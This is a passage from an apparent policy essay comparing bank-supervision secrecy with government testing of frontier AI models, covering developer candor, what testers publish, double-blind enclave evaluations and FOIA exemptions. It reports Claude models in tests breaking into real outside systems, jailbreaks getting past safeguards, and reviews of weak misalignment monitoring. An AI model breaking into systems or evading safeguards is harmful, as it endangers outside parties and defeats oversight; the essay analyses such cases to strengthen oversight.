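| Starting point | 30% | 40% | 20 | 25 | 12 |
| Better secrecy | 2% | 40% | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Stronger compulsion | 30% | 80% | 40 | 25 | 40 |

At the starting point, the developer is better off by 13 if it keeps quiet. Better secrecy makes telling testers slightly better for it than silence, as does any leak risk below 4%. Stronger compulsion has the same effect even if the leak risk stays at 30%. Secrecy and compulsion can therefore substitute for each other, which helps explain why Chief Judge Wright saw so little force in the candor argument when the OCC could compel banks to disclose.

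But secrecy alone may not persuade a developer to tell testers what it knows. Even if nothing ever leaked, the developer would still lose 10 by telling, and it would expect to lose less by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was below one in three. A government that cannot compel answers therefore still needs testers who can find some problems themselves. The example also leaves out the help testers might give in repairing the weakness, which could reduce the loss from the delay to less than 10.

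### Whether secrecy itself produces candor

The bank studies of publicity measured what depositors, investors and regulators did, but not what bankers told examiners. That would be hard to measure because a researcher would have to know what the bankers had held back.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 published a report on the risks of its models and gave a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied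 a speedup of 1.97.

Anthropic was franker about its uncertainty in private, and because the company, subject and month were the same, the audience probably accounts for much of the difference. But Anthropic is only one company, it had agreed to the review, and METR had no power to act against it. Anthropic might have written differently for an agency that could stop a release.

Anthropic also volunteered bad news in public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which the company disclosed in the August report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other awkward items from the same report, including unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Companies can evidently be candid without secrecy, although it may be easier to admit a failure once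 it has ended.

Sometimes the developer does not know about the problem either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, mistakenly connected to the internet, broke into real outside systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling records for METR in August, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A promise of secrecy could not have brought out the fourth incident earlier, because Anthropic did not yet know about it, but the request for records led the company to find it.

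### The order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the President signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order used export control powers and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company as saying it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to comply. Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Both models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on the administration's "de facto" licensing system.

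Transformer says the apparent trigger for the order was a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. No government test led to the order, and the classified testing process did not yet exist. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the episode made it harder to predict how the administration would act on information from its own tests.

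A developer could conclude from this that information about a weakness can make it lose the whole product, at least for a time, which is a reason to tell the government less. But it could also conclude that silence may not help, because a customer or rival can report the weakness first.

The numerical example shows that the fear of a government order is likely to cancel the benefit of secrecy. With a 2% leak risk, telling costs the developer 11 and silence costs 12. If any weakness the government learns about also carries a 5% chance of an order that costs the developer 100, the cost of telling rises by 5, to 16. The cost of silence rises only to 14, because the developer faces the order only if the testers discover the weakness.

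Suppose instead that the chance of an order is 5% when the developer comes forward and 25% when the testers find the weakness unaided. The expected loss from staying silent is then 22, which is again more than the expected loss from telling. Developers' willingness to speak up depends on whether they believe the government treats them better for it.

General pressure on a company does not create that belief. In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude, a step that a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Fear of such treatment may persuade developers to submit their models for testing. But if the government might punish a company whether or not it has been candid, the threat gives the company no added reason to tell testers what it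 knows.

The June order did not visibly stop Anthropic from disclosing problems, since its August report and its deeper cooperation with METR both came later. But those disclosures went to the public and to a nonprofit, so they do not show what Anthropic, or any other developer, now tells the government's testers.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

METR's work suggests that a developer can confide in a reviewer that will publish its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's.

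Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older and stricter terms. They worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions during its checks. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also published their judgment that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but not the examples that had convinced them, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

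METR used a different arrangement in November for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

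Anthropic continued to work with METR after METR published criticism of it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR later received deeper access. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also disclosed whether redacted information had affected the conclusions.

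METR has to keep leaks rare for this to work. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organization. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on its evaluation can see what it writes. New employees practice answering awkward questions. METR warns staff not to name sensitive meetings in calendars that appear on room displays, or to bet in public prediction markets on subjects they may know about through work. They should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a later refusal to comment would then suggest that it has access. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

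The risk of leaks is still real. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a less obvious leak, in which evaluators who work with several companies unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest temporary accounts, limits on what each evaluator can see and reading rooms on the developer's premises.

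Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the comparison and rejects it because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This makes METR a weaker check, but it may also be one reason Anthropic shares so much with METR. An agency that can block a release should not expect developers to be as candid with it just because it copies METR's codenames and access controls.

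Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgment at all while the science is young. Without settled methods for measuring the risk, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator weighed the hidden evidence well. METR's statements about redactions help readers see where this problem arises but do not let them check the reasoning. The objection is a good reason to limit secrecy to the details that need it, even when a trusted reviewer has seen everything.

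### What the government can promise or require

A government that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation could start by limiting how it uses what they disclose. It might promise not to punish a developer for a weakness the developer reported promptly, or to allow a fixed time for repairs before taking other action. Executive Order 14409 lists restrictions on "use" among the protections for developers, but the August 2026 framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes such a promise.

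The promise needs an exception for imminent danger. If a developer reported that criminals were already using its model to shut down hospitals, no government could wait for the repair period to end. The exception should be narrow and its terms known in advance, or developers will assume that it covers everything. The promise also has to bind officials outside CAISI. CAISI and the bureau that issued the June 12 order both belong to the Commerce Department, so a commitment by CAISI alone would do little to reassure a developer.

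Another option is to separate testers from enforcers. The testers would keep the developer's disclosures to themselves and pass on only their conclusions, or only findings above an agreed level of danger. Bank examiners do not work this way, since what they learn can lead directly to an enforcement order. They can combine the two roles because banks have to admit them. CAISI has more to gain from separation, but enforcers would then have to act on conclusions they could not fully check, and a serious warning might arrive late. Letting enforcers see the evidence in an emergency would reduce that danger but make developers somewhat less candid.

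The legislature could also require developers to tell testers about specified events, such as a safeguard failing or a model breaking into an outside system. A developer that concealed such an event could then be punished for its silence, which the general law on false statements rarely allows. The requirement would also apply to developers that do not value the testers' goodwill.

A duty to disclose only known problems would reward developers for not looking for them. Anthropic's fourth incident shows why the duty should also cover records, such as transcripts of a model's actions, so that testers can look for problems themselves. Congress would need to define the reportable events carefully, because a vague duty would encourage developers to report everything and make the serious cases hard to find.

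While testing remains voluntary, limits on use and separating testers from enforcers are worth their drawbacks, because the government has little else to offer developers. The worked example implies that if Congress creates a duty to disclose with real penalties, the government can relax some of the secrecy without making developers less candid. These recommendations are inferences from the two systems, since no government has tried the alternatives side by side.

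### Signs that developers are holding back

Testers can record who found each problem first. Suppose they confirm 20 weaknesses in a developer's models each year, and the developer had volunteered 12 of them in the first year but only 3 in the second. The testers would then have good reason to ask when the developer learned of the other 17. The drop does not prove concealment, because the testers may have become quicker at finding weaknesses.

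The quality of the information matters too. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often receive limited information they cannot verify and have only days to work. AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test may only reflect a tight release schedule. It is more worrying if a developer starts sending summaries instead of raw transcripts, or if its lawyers start answering questions that its engineers used to answer.

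An explanation that changes under scrutiny is another warning sign. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins during testing were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. An honest first account can also turn out to be wrong, so testers should compare the first account with what the developer's staff knew when they wrote it.

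Reports from outsiders provide a further check. If Amazon or an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that the developer had never seen, the developer's testing may be weak, but if the developer's internal records show that it had known about the jailbreak for weeks, it chose not to tell the testers.

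## Deciding which findings to publish and which to keep back

By the end of a test, the testers have their own results, the developer's disclosures and many private opinions. They have to decide which of these to publish, and when. Bank supervisors face a similar decision, and they publish more than their reputation for secrecy suggests.

### What bank supervisors publish

The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve publish their examination manuals and the definitions of the CAMELS grades. The worst overall grade, a 5, means that a bank needs immediate outside help to survive. Outsiders cannot see which banks have that grade, but they can read the standard and argue that it is too strict or too lax.

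Supervisors also publish aggregate figures. Every quarter the FDIC reports the number of "problem banks", those with an overall grade of 4 or 5, and their combined assets. The Federal Reserve reports what share of large banking firms have satisfactory ratings. The public can see from these figures whether supervisors are finding more trouble than before.

Supervisors even publish some test results bank by bank. The Federal Reserve's stress tests, for example, project each large bank's losses and capital in a hypothetical severe recession. The practice began in May 2009, during the financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve announced that 10 of the 19 largest bank holding companies needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Investors took the news calmly, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise themselves.

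Another exception is closer to what an AI testing agency needs. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, examiners assess how well a bank serves the credit needs of its local area, including poorer neighborhoods. Since 1990 they have had to write each evaluation in two parts. The public part gives the rating, the conclusions and the facts behind them. The confidential part holds anything that identifies customers or staff, plus statements that the agency considers too sensitive or speculative to disclose. A bank's record of serving its local area is a similar subject to the consumer credit violations that Consumers Union failed to obtain in 1978, and bad news about either is unlikely to cause a run.

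Bank examination secrecy mainly covers the examiners' view of a named bank's soundness. Outsiders can still consult the detailed balance sheet that every insured bank must file each quarter, which the agencies put online. People who want to judge an AI model have no such standard accounts. They rely on the results the developer chooses to release and on whatever they can test themselves afterward, so they lose more when the official finding is secret.

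### What CAISI has published, and what it has not

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Only a handful became public reports. In late 2024, CAISI, then under an earlier name, published joint tests with AISI of two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its later reports covered the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and, in spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the unpublished evaluations may have covered unfinished models, for which a public report would have been premature, so the low share does not by itself prove excessive secrecy.

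In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But the pause covered every public report, including findings that would not help anyone carry out an attack.

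Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within the month. In a letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he supported the NSA's security work but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and argued that outside researchers build on published evaluations.

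The pause was partial. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23 CAISI and AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another model with public weights, scored 24%. Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers did not name the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

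The testers also disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so the report could not show whether the American safeguards worked. A hospital comparing the products would have learned much more about Kimi K3 than about its American rivals. There may be an innocent explanation, since American developers lend their models under agreements that might promise anonymity, while Kimi K3 was already on the market. But if only foreign developers are named, readers may reasonably wonder whether officials are choosing results to suit a policy.

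That suspicion is harder to dismiss when the testers are close to politicians. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A rule that fixed in advance which results to publish would give political officials less room to release only the convenient ones.

CAISI has been more open about methods. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November CAISI sought public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super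 Intelligence. Such documents are the closest American equivalent of an examination manual, but they do not explain how the government decides whether a model is a covered frontier model.

### The rules that outsiders cannot read

Developers need the August 2026 framework to know how the government will treat a covered model. It was ready by its August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through it with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the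 details. A nonprofit that sued for the framework under FOIA received 132 pages in September, nearly all redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The White House has not publicly explained the decision. It did not answer when Semafor asked why, and Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else.

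The White House made the benchmarking process classified in the executive order, which suggests a security argument for secrecy. If the framework gave the exact threshold for a covered model, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. A hostile government could also learn which cyber abilities American officials can measure. But this argument supports removing only some passages. Officials had already described the framework to staff from several companies, and Semafor reports that they planned a public event to promote it, which suggests that much of it is not very sensitive.

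The Cato Institute objects that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. An official evaluation gives the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, but people cannot rely on it if they do not know the criteria, the evaluators or the results. The institute argues that outsiders may suspect favoritism when the government clears a model and be just as suspicious when it blocks one.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the secrecy is worse because the testing is voluntary only in name. Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The think tank warns that, with no public criteria for trusted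 partners, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The think tank plainly distrusts this administration, but the risk would be the same with the parties reversed. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more narrowly that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA sets the standard, since it shares the work on the threshold with the Treasury and CISA. The federation would keep the tests classified but bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and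 technical staff. It would also have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The assessments would take longer, but somebody outside the deciding agencies could catch a mistake.

Bank agencies also write and apply their own standards. This is acceptable partly because the standards, including the criteria for CAMELS grades, are public, so Congress, courts and academics can criticize them without seeing any particular bank's results. The White House, by contrast, explained its AI testing standards only to the companies it chose to invite.

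Secrecy may also keep developers away from review. According to Semafor, companies that officials did not brief might not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers cannot recall a model's weights after release.

### What AISI publishes

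AISI has published scores for named American models. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 succeeded on average at 71.4% of AISI's hardest cyber tasks and Mythos at 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while no model completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Readers learn how capable the models are and what kind of task they faced, but not the steps of an attack.

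UK AISI also publishes combined results, much as the FDIC does for problem banks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests that began in November 2023. UK AISI said it chose to test the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest cyber model of its type when it came out, and it announced in advance that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis. Announcing the selection rule makes it harder to accuse testers of singling out a developer.

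AISI still decides for itself what to release, so its practice shows that publication is possible but doesn't guarantee it. The practice still weakens the argument that security requires testers to keep results for named American models secret.

### A sample test record

In this invented example, a developer gives the government access to a new model from May 4 to May 28 and plans to release it on June 1. The table lists eight items from the testers' file to show how a testing agency might sort its findings. The "bank rule" column gives the closest equivalent in bank supervision, and the last column gives a default that the agency could depart from if it recorded a reason.

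| Item in the file | Who could suffer from release | When that reason expires | Bank rule | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test took place | The developer, if the model is still unannounced | When the developer announces the model | Public, since the law requires regular examinations | Publish at release |
| Access: safeguards switched off, no training data | The developer, slightly | At release | Legal powers public, their use at one bank secret | Publish at release |
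| Criteria: "high concern" if the model completes a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Nobody, if the details of the simulation stay secret | There is no reason to withhold them | Public | Publish before testing |
| Overall judgment: high concern, with 4 of 10 attempts completed | The developer and its shareholders | Once the developer has checked the facts and released the model | Soundness ratings secret, stress-test results public | Publish at release |
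| Safeguards: blocked 188 of 200 harmful requests, but experts got past them in six hours | Possible victims, if attackers seek out a weak model; the developer | After repair, or after 90 days | Secret | Publish a broad result at release and the figures later |
| Unfixed weakness: the prompts that worked | Possible victims | After repair or a final deadline; never for some weapons details | Secret | Tell those who can fix it, publish later |
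| Trade secrets: how the developer built its filter | The developer | When rivals know the method or nobody uses it | Secret | Withhold, review after three years |
| Opinions: a tester's memo calling the score too low | The tester and the developer | Gradually, over some years | Secret | Withhold, but publish the uncertainty |

The defaults mostly match the bank rules. The only clear differences are over the overall judgment and the strength of the safeguards, which the bank rules would keep secret indefinitely because they concern one firm's condition. That secrecy is mostly justified by the fear of bank runs, which has little relevance to AI models. On the criteria, the defaults match the bank rules, but the White House takes a different position.

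The public learns more from hearing only that an AI model was tested than from hearing that a bank was examined, because examiners visit every bank, while AI testing is voluntary. Knowing that the government tested one model and not another is therefore useful to a customer. The agency also needs a publication deadline that doesn't depend on release, because a developer could keep a model for its own use and never release it. The agency could publish at release or six months after the test, whichever comes first, and extend the six months only if the model is not in use.

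When the agency publishes a judgment, it should also publish what access its testers had to the model. With the safeguards switched on, the model in the example might have refused to attack anything and completed none of the 10 attempts.

The safeguards blocked 188 of 200 requests, or 94%, but experts needed only six hours to get past them, so the success rate alone can mislead. For every model, the agency could state at release whether experts got around the safeguards within hours, within days or not at all during the test. Attackers would learn something from this, but they can try the safeguards themselves once the model is public. The agency could publish the detailed figures after the repair or after 90 days, a common deadline for publishing ordinary software flaws.

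Once the testers have confirmed that a flaw is repaired, the agency could publish the prompts that exploited it, unless those prompts would still work on other companies' models. An attack before the repair would strengthen the case for publishing details sooner, since potential victims would need them.

The developer should have to identify each trade secret and explain how a rival could use it, since otherwise it could apply the label to anything embarrassing. Like METR, the agency could disclose whether it removed material and whether that material affected the conclusion. If the tester writes in the memo that the score is too low because the software tools crashed in two attempts, the agency should report publicly that the tools crashed and that the true score may be higher, but it need not identify the tester or quote the memo. The D.C. Circuit drew a similar line in 1992, when it protected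 examiners' opinions but made the agencies hand over the facts.

A developer could refuse to take part on these terms, and an agency without legal powers would have to bargain. The agency could compromise on the exact scores and the timing before it agreed to keep the criteria or the existence of the test secret. If either of those were secret, outsiders could not tell what standard the government had applied, or to whom.

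### When "pass" looks like a government seal

If the agency published only the word "pass", many readers would assume the model was safe. They might rely on the model for medical advice even though the testers had looked only at cyberattacks. Banks are not allowed to advertise their ratings, but an AI developer would have good reason to use "pass" in its marketing.

A small test also cannot rule out much. A model that succeeds at an attack one time in five will fail 10 attempts in a row about 11% of the time, and would then pass a test it should have failed.

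A pass also may not show why the model passed. The model may not be capable enough to do serious harm, or its safeguards may be strong. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, which is little reassurance about a more capable successor. An update can also change the model after the test, so a result from May might not apply to the version on sale in July.

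The Cato Institute also questions whether a developer that made a false safety claim but got the government's approval would still be liable for the damage. The developer could at least argue in court that it had relied on the government's judgment.

The agency should publish more than a one-word judgment. Its report should give the version tested, the dates, the access testers had, the number of attempts and the dangers that nobody tested for. The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test results in similar detail. The agency could also make developers agree to link to the full report whenever they quote the judgment. Some readers will still see the judgment as a seal of approval, but publishing nothing would not prevent that, since people can also infer approval from the government's decision to let a release go ahead.

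### Summaries that give too much away

A short summary can be dangerous even if it leaves out the method. If the agency reports that "the model broke into hospital networks through a flaw in a common brand of router," attackers learn where to look. The agency could instead report that "the model broke into a simulated corporate network with no active defenders," which gives customers a fair idea of the danger and attackers little help. In biology, the agency can likewise state how much a model helped novices without naming the organism or the step the model made easier.

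Averages and totals can also reveal what the agency meant to hide. In the first quarter of 2018, the number of problem banks fell from 95 to 92, but their combined assets jumped from $13.9 billion to $56.4 billion. At least one large bank had evidently joined the list, and newspapers soon identified it as an American subsidiary of Deutsche Bank.

Such deductions are much easier when there are only a few leading AI developers. Suppose the agency reports that three unnamed models averaged 60% on a test, and two of the developers have published their scores of 50% and 55%. The three scores must add up to 180, so the third model scored 75%. Averaging American models' scores, as CAISI and AISI did for the Kimi K3 report, offers weak protection once some individual scores are public.

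Before publication, the agency could give the draft summary to someone who has not seen the confidential file and ask that person to work out what is missing. If the reviewer can identify something the summary leaves unnamed, or calculate a withheld score from the average and the other scores, the agency has to rewrite the summary or delay publication. It should not rely on averaging to hide anything that would be dangerous to reveal.

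### Test questions that publication would spoil

Publishing test questions can ruin the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes the questions and answers, a model may score well from memory. This problem, called benchmark contamination, can arise without any intent to cheat.

Taylor (2026), who established CAISI and so knows government testing well, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety tests should be public and interpretable. When tests are public, outsiders can judge whether the questions measure anything important, and other laboratories can repeat the tests. One NIST program instead grades models on data that developers cannot see beforehand (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The Kimi K3 testers used both public and private tests.

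An agency can get some of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by publishing old questions and writing new ones. If it had 200 questions, it could publish and replace 50 after each year's tests, so that outsiders could check the quality of the set without seeing the questions still in use. This requires a steady supply of new questions, which for cyber or biological risks only a small number of experts can write.

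The Federal Reserve long used timing to keep banks from gaming its stress tests. It tested banks' balance sheets as they stood on December 31 but did not publish the final scenario until February, when it was too late for a bank to change the holdings being tested. In late 2025 it began taking public comments on the scenarios beforehand, accepting some risk of gaming in exchange for openness. An AI agency could similarly have the developer submit a fixed version of the model before the agency revealed anything about the test. That would protect the test of that model, but the developer could train its next model on the questions the agency had revealed.

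A developer can also see, and could record, unpublished questions that testers send to a model running on its computers. The testers could run the model on their own machines, but then the developer would have to give them the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Contracts usually forbid the developer to keep the questions, but testers have to trust it to comply.

### How the double-blind pilot worked

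*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind tried in August 2026 with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the nonprofits OpenMined and AVERI, and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

The test ran inside a secure enclave, part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. Each side submitted its confidential material and approved the program that would run. The enclave produced cryptographic evidence that it was running that program and nothing else. In systems of this kind, each side releases the key to its encrypted material only after checking the evidence. The model then answers the questions inside the enclave, and the evaluators receive the results.

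OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, first by AVERI with unreleased questions from MLCommons and then by Singapore's institute with its own questions. Google could see neither the questions nor the model's answers. Anthropic and AISI had tried the method in 2024, but only with an old public model, GPT-2, and public data, so neither side had a real secret to protect. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined on tests that keep data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov.

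The pilot shows that a government could keep its test questions secret from a developer without taking possession of the model. That weakens one reason for hiding the rest of the process, since an agency can publish its criteria with less risk when its questions are secure.

The enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators still had to trust the hardware and the system that produced the evidence, though this took far less trust than relying on a promise. The pilot also used a small model, Flash-Lite, and prepared sets of questions. A cyber test in which a model works for hours with software tools would be harder to run this way, as would red teaming by experts who adjust their approach after each answer.

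Developers often add filters to the model and monitor customers' accounts for suspicious behavior, and a test of the weights alone would miss these safeguards. A digital fingerprint could prove that the developer later sold the same weights that were tested, but somebody would have to check it after every update.

The secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. A developer that cannot see the questions or answers cannot point out that a question was ambiguous or that the grading was wrong, and it cannot fix a weakness until the evaluators describe it. The evaluators could show the developer the failed questions after the test, but would then have to replace those questions.

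Outsiders face the same obstacle, because they cannot tell whether hidden questions are good. Cotra's objection to private judgment therefore applies here too. Evaluators can use cryptography to prove that they ran a particular test, but not that the test measured the right danger. Publishing the criteria and the retired questions would let outsiders judge whether it did.

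## Choosing the law that protects what is kept back

When someone requests a withheld finding under FOIA, the agency must release the record or name an exemption that covers it. Bank supervisors have their own exemption, but government AI testers must fit each record into exemptions that Congress wrote for other purposes.

An exemption generally allows an agency to refuse a request for a record but does not prohibit the agency from releasing it. Banks get that prohibition from the CSI rules. A developer that wants a dependable promise of confidentiality therefore needs both a legal ground for refusing requests and a rule that binds officials. An agreement with CAISI can restrict what officials volunteer, but it cannot create an exemption, because a court applies the statute if a requester sues.

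### The exemption Congress wrote for banks

Exemption 8 covers matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that a financial regulator prepares or uses. The words "related to" extend the exemption to letters, internal memos and a bank's replies. After *Heimann*, an agency had to show only that a document belonged to this category, not that its release would do harm.

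Congress reduced that advantage in 2016. Under most exemptions, an agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), a case about a monitor's report on the bank HSBC, the D.C. Circuit applied this requirement to Exemption 8 and sent the dispute back to the trial court. Bank supervisors can still rely on an unusually broad exemption, but they must also explain the harm they foresee from disclosure.

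Whether Exemption 8 applies depends on which agency holds the record. CAISI and the NSA do not supervise financial institutions, so the exemption does not cover their reports on a model. But if the OCC examined a bank's use of the same model and copied the test results into its report, the OCC could probably claim the exemption for that copy.

### What AI testers have to rely on

The invented test file from the previous section shows how the general exemptions work. It contains the model's score (4 of 10 simulated attacks completed), a description of the developer's filter, a memo in which a tester calls the score too low, and the prompts that got past the safeguards.

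The filter is the easiest item to protect. According to the Department of Justice guide to FOIA, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and is privileged or confidential. The D.C. Circuit defines a trade secret narrowly, as something directly related to how a company makes its product. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* describes a case in which the court ruled that health and safety data from clinical studies were not trade secrets, because their connection to production was "tangential at best". A description of a filter fits the definition, but the score of 4 out of 10 looks more like the clinical data.

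The agency could still argue that the score is confidential commercial information under Exemption 4. The Supreme Court made that argument easier in 2019, when it held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. But the exemption covers only information obtained from a "person", a term that excludes federal agencies, and the government's own testers produced the score. Exemption 4 would probably protect the score only if it revealed something the developer had supplied.

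A statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), partly fills this gap. It lets a federal laboratory working with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement protect results the laboratory produces for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential business information had the company supplied them. Whether CAISI could use this protection for a test depends on the legal form of its agreement with the developer. Even if it could not, the statute is a useful precedent because it protects the government's own findings and limits how long that protection lasts.

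Exemption 5 suits the tester's memo. It covers internal government communications that a court would not order the agency to hand over in ordinary litigation, including legal advice and the opinions officials exchange before a decision. The protection for those opinions ends after 25 years. It does not extend to rules that an agency has adopted and is applying, which lawyers call its working law. If CAISI adopted "3 of 10 attempts" as its threshold for high concern, it could not withhold that threshold as part of its deliberations.

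The prompts might qualify for Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, an authorized official has to identify the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. Officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Classification also limits who at the developer can read the prompts. If the engineers who maintain the safeguard have no security clearance, classifying the prompts to keep them from attackers could delay the repair.

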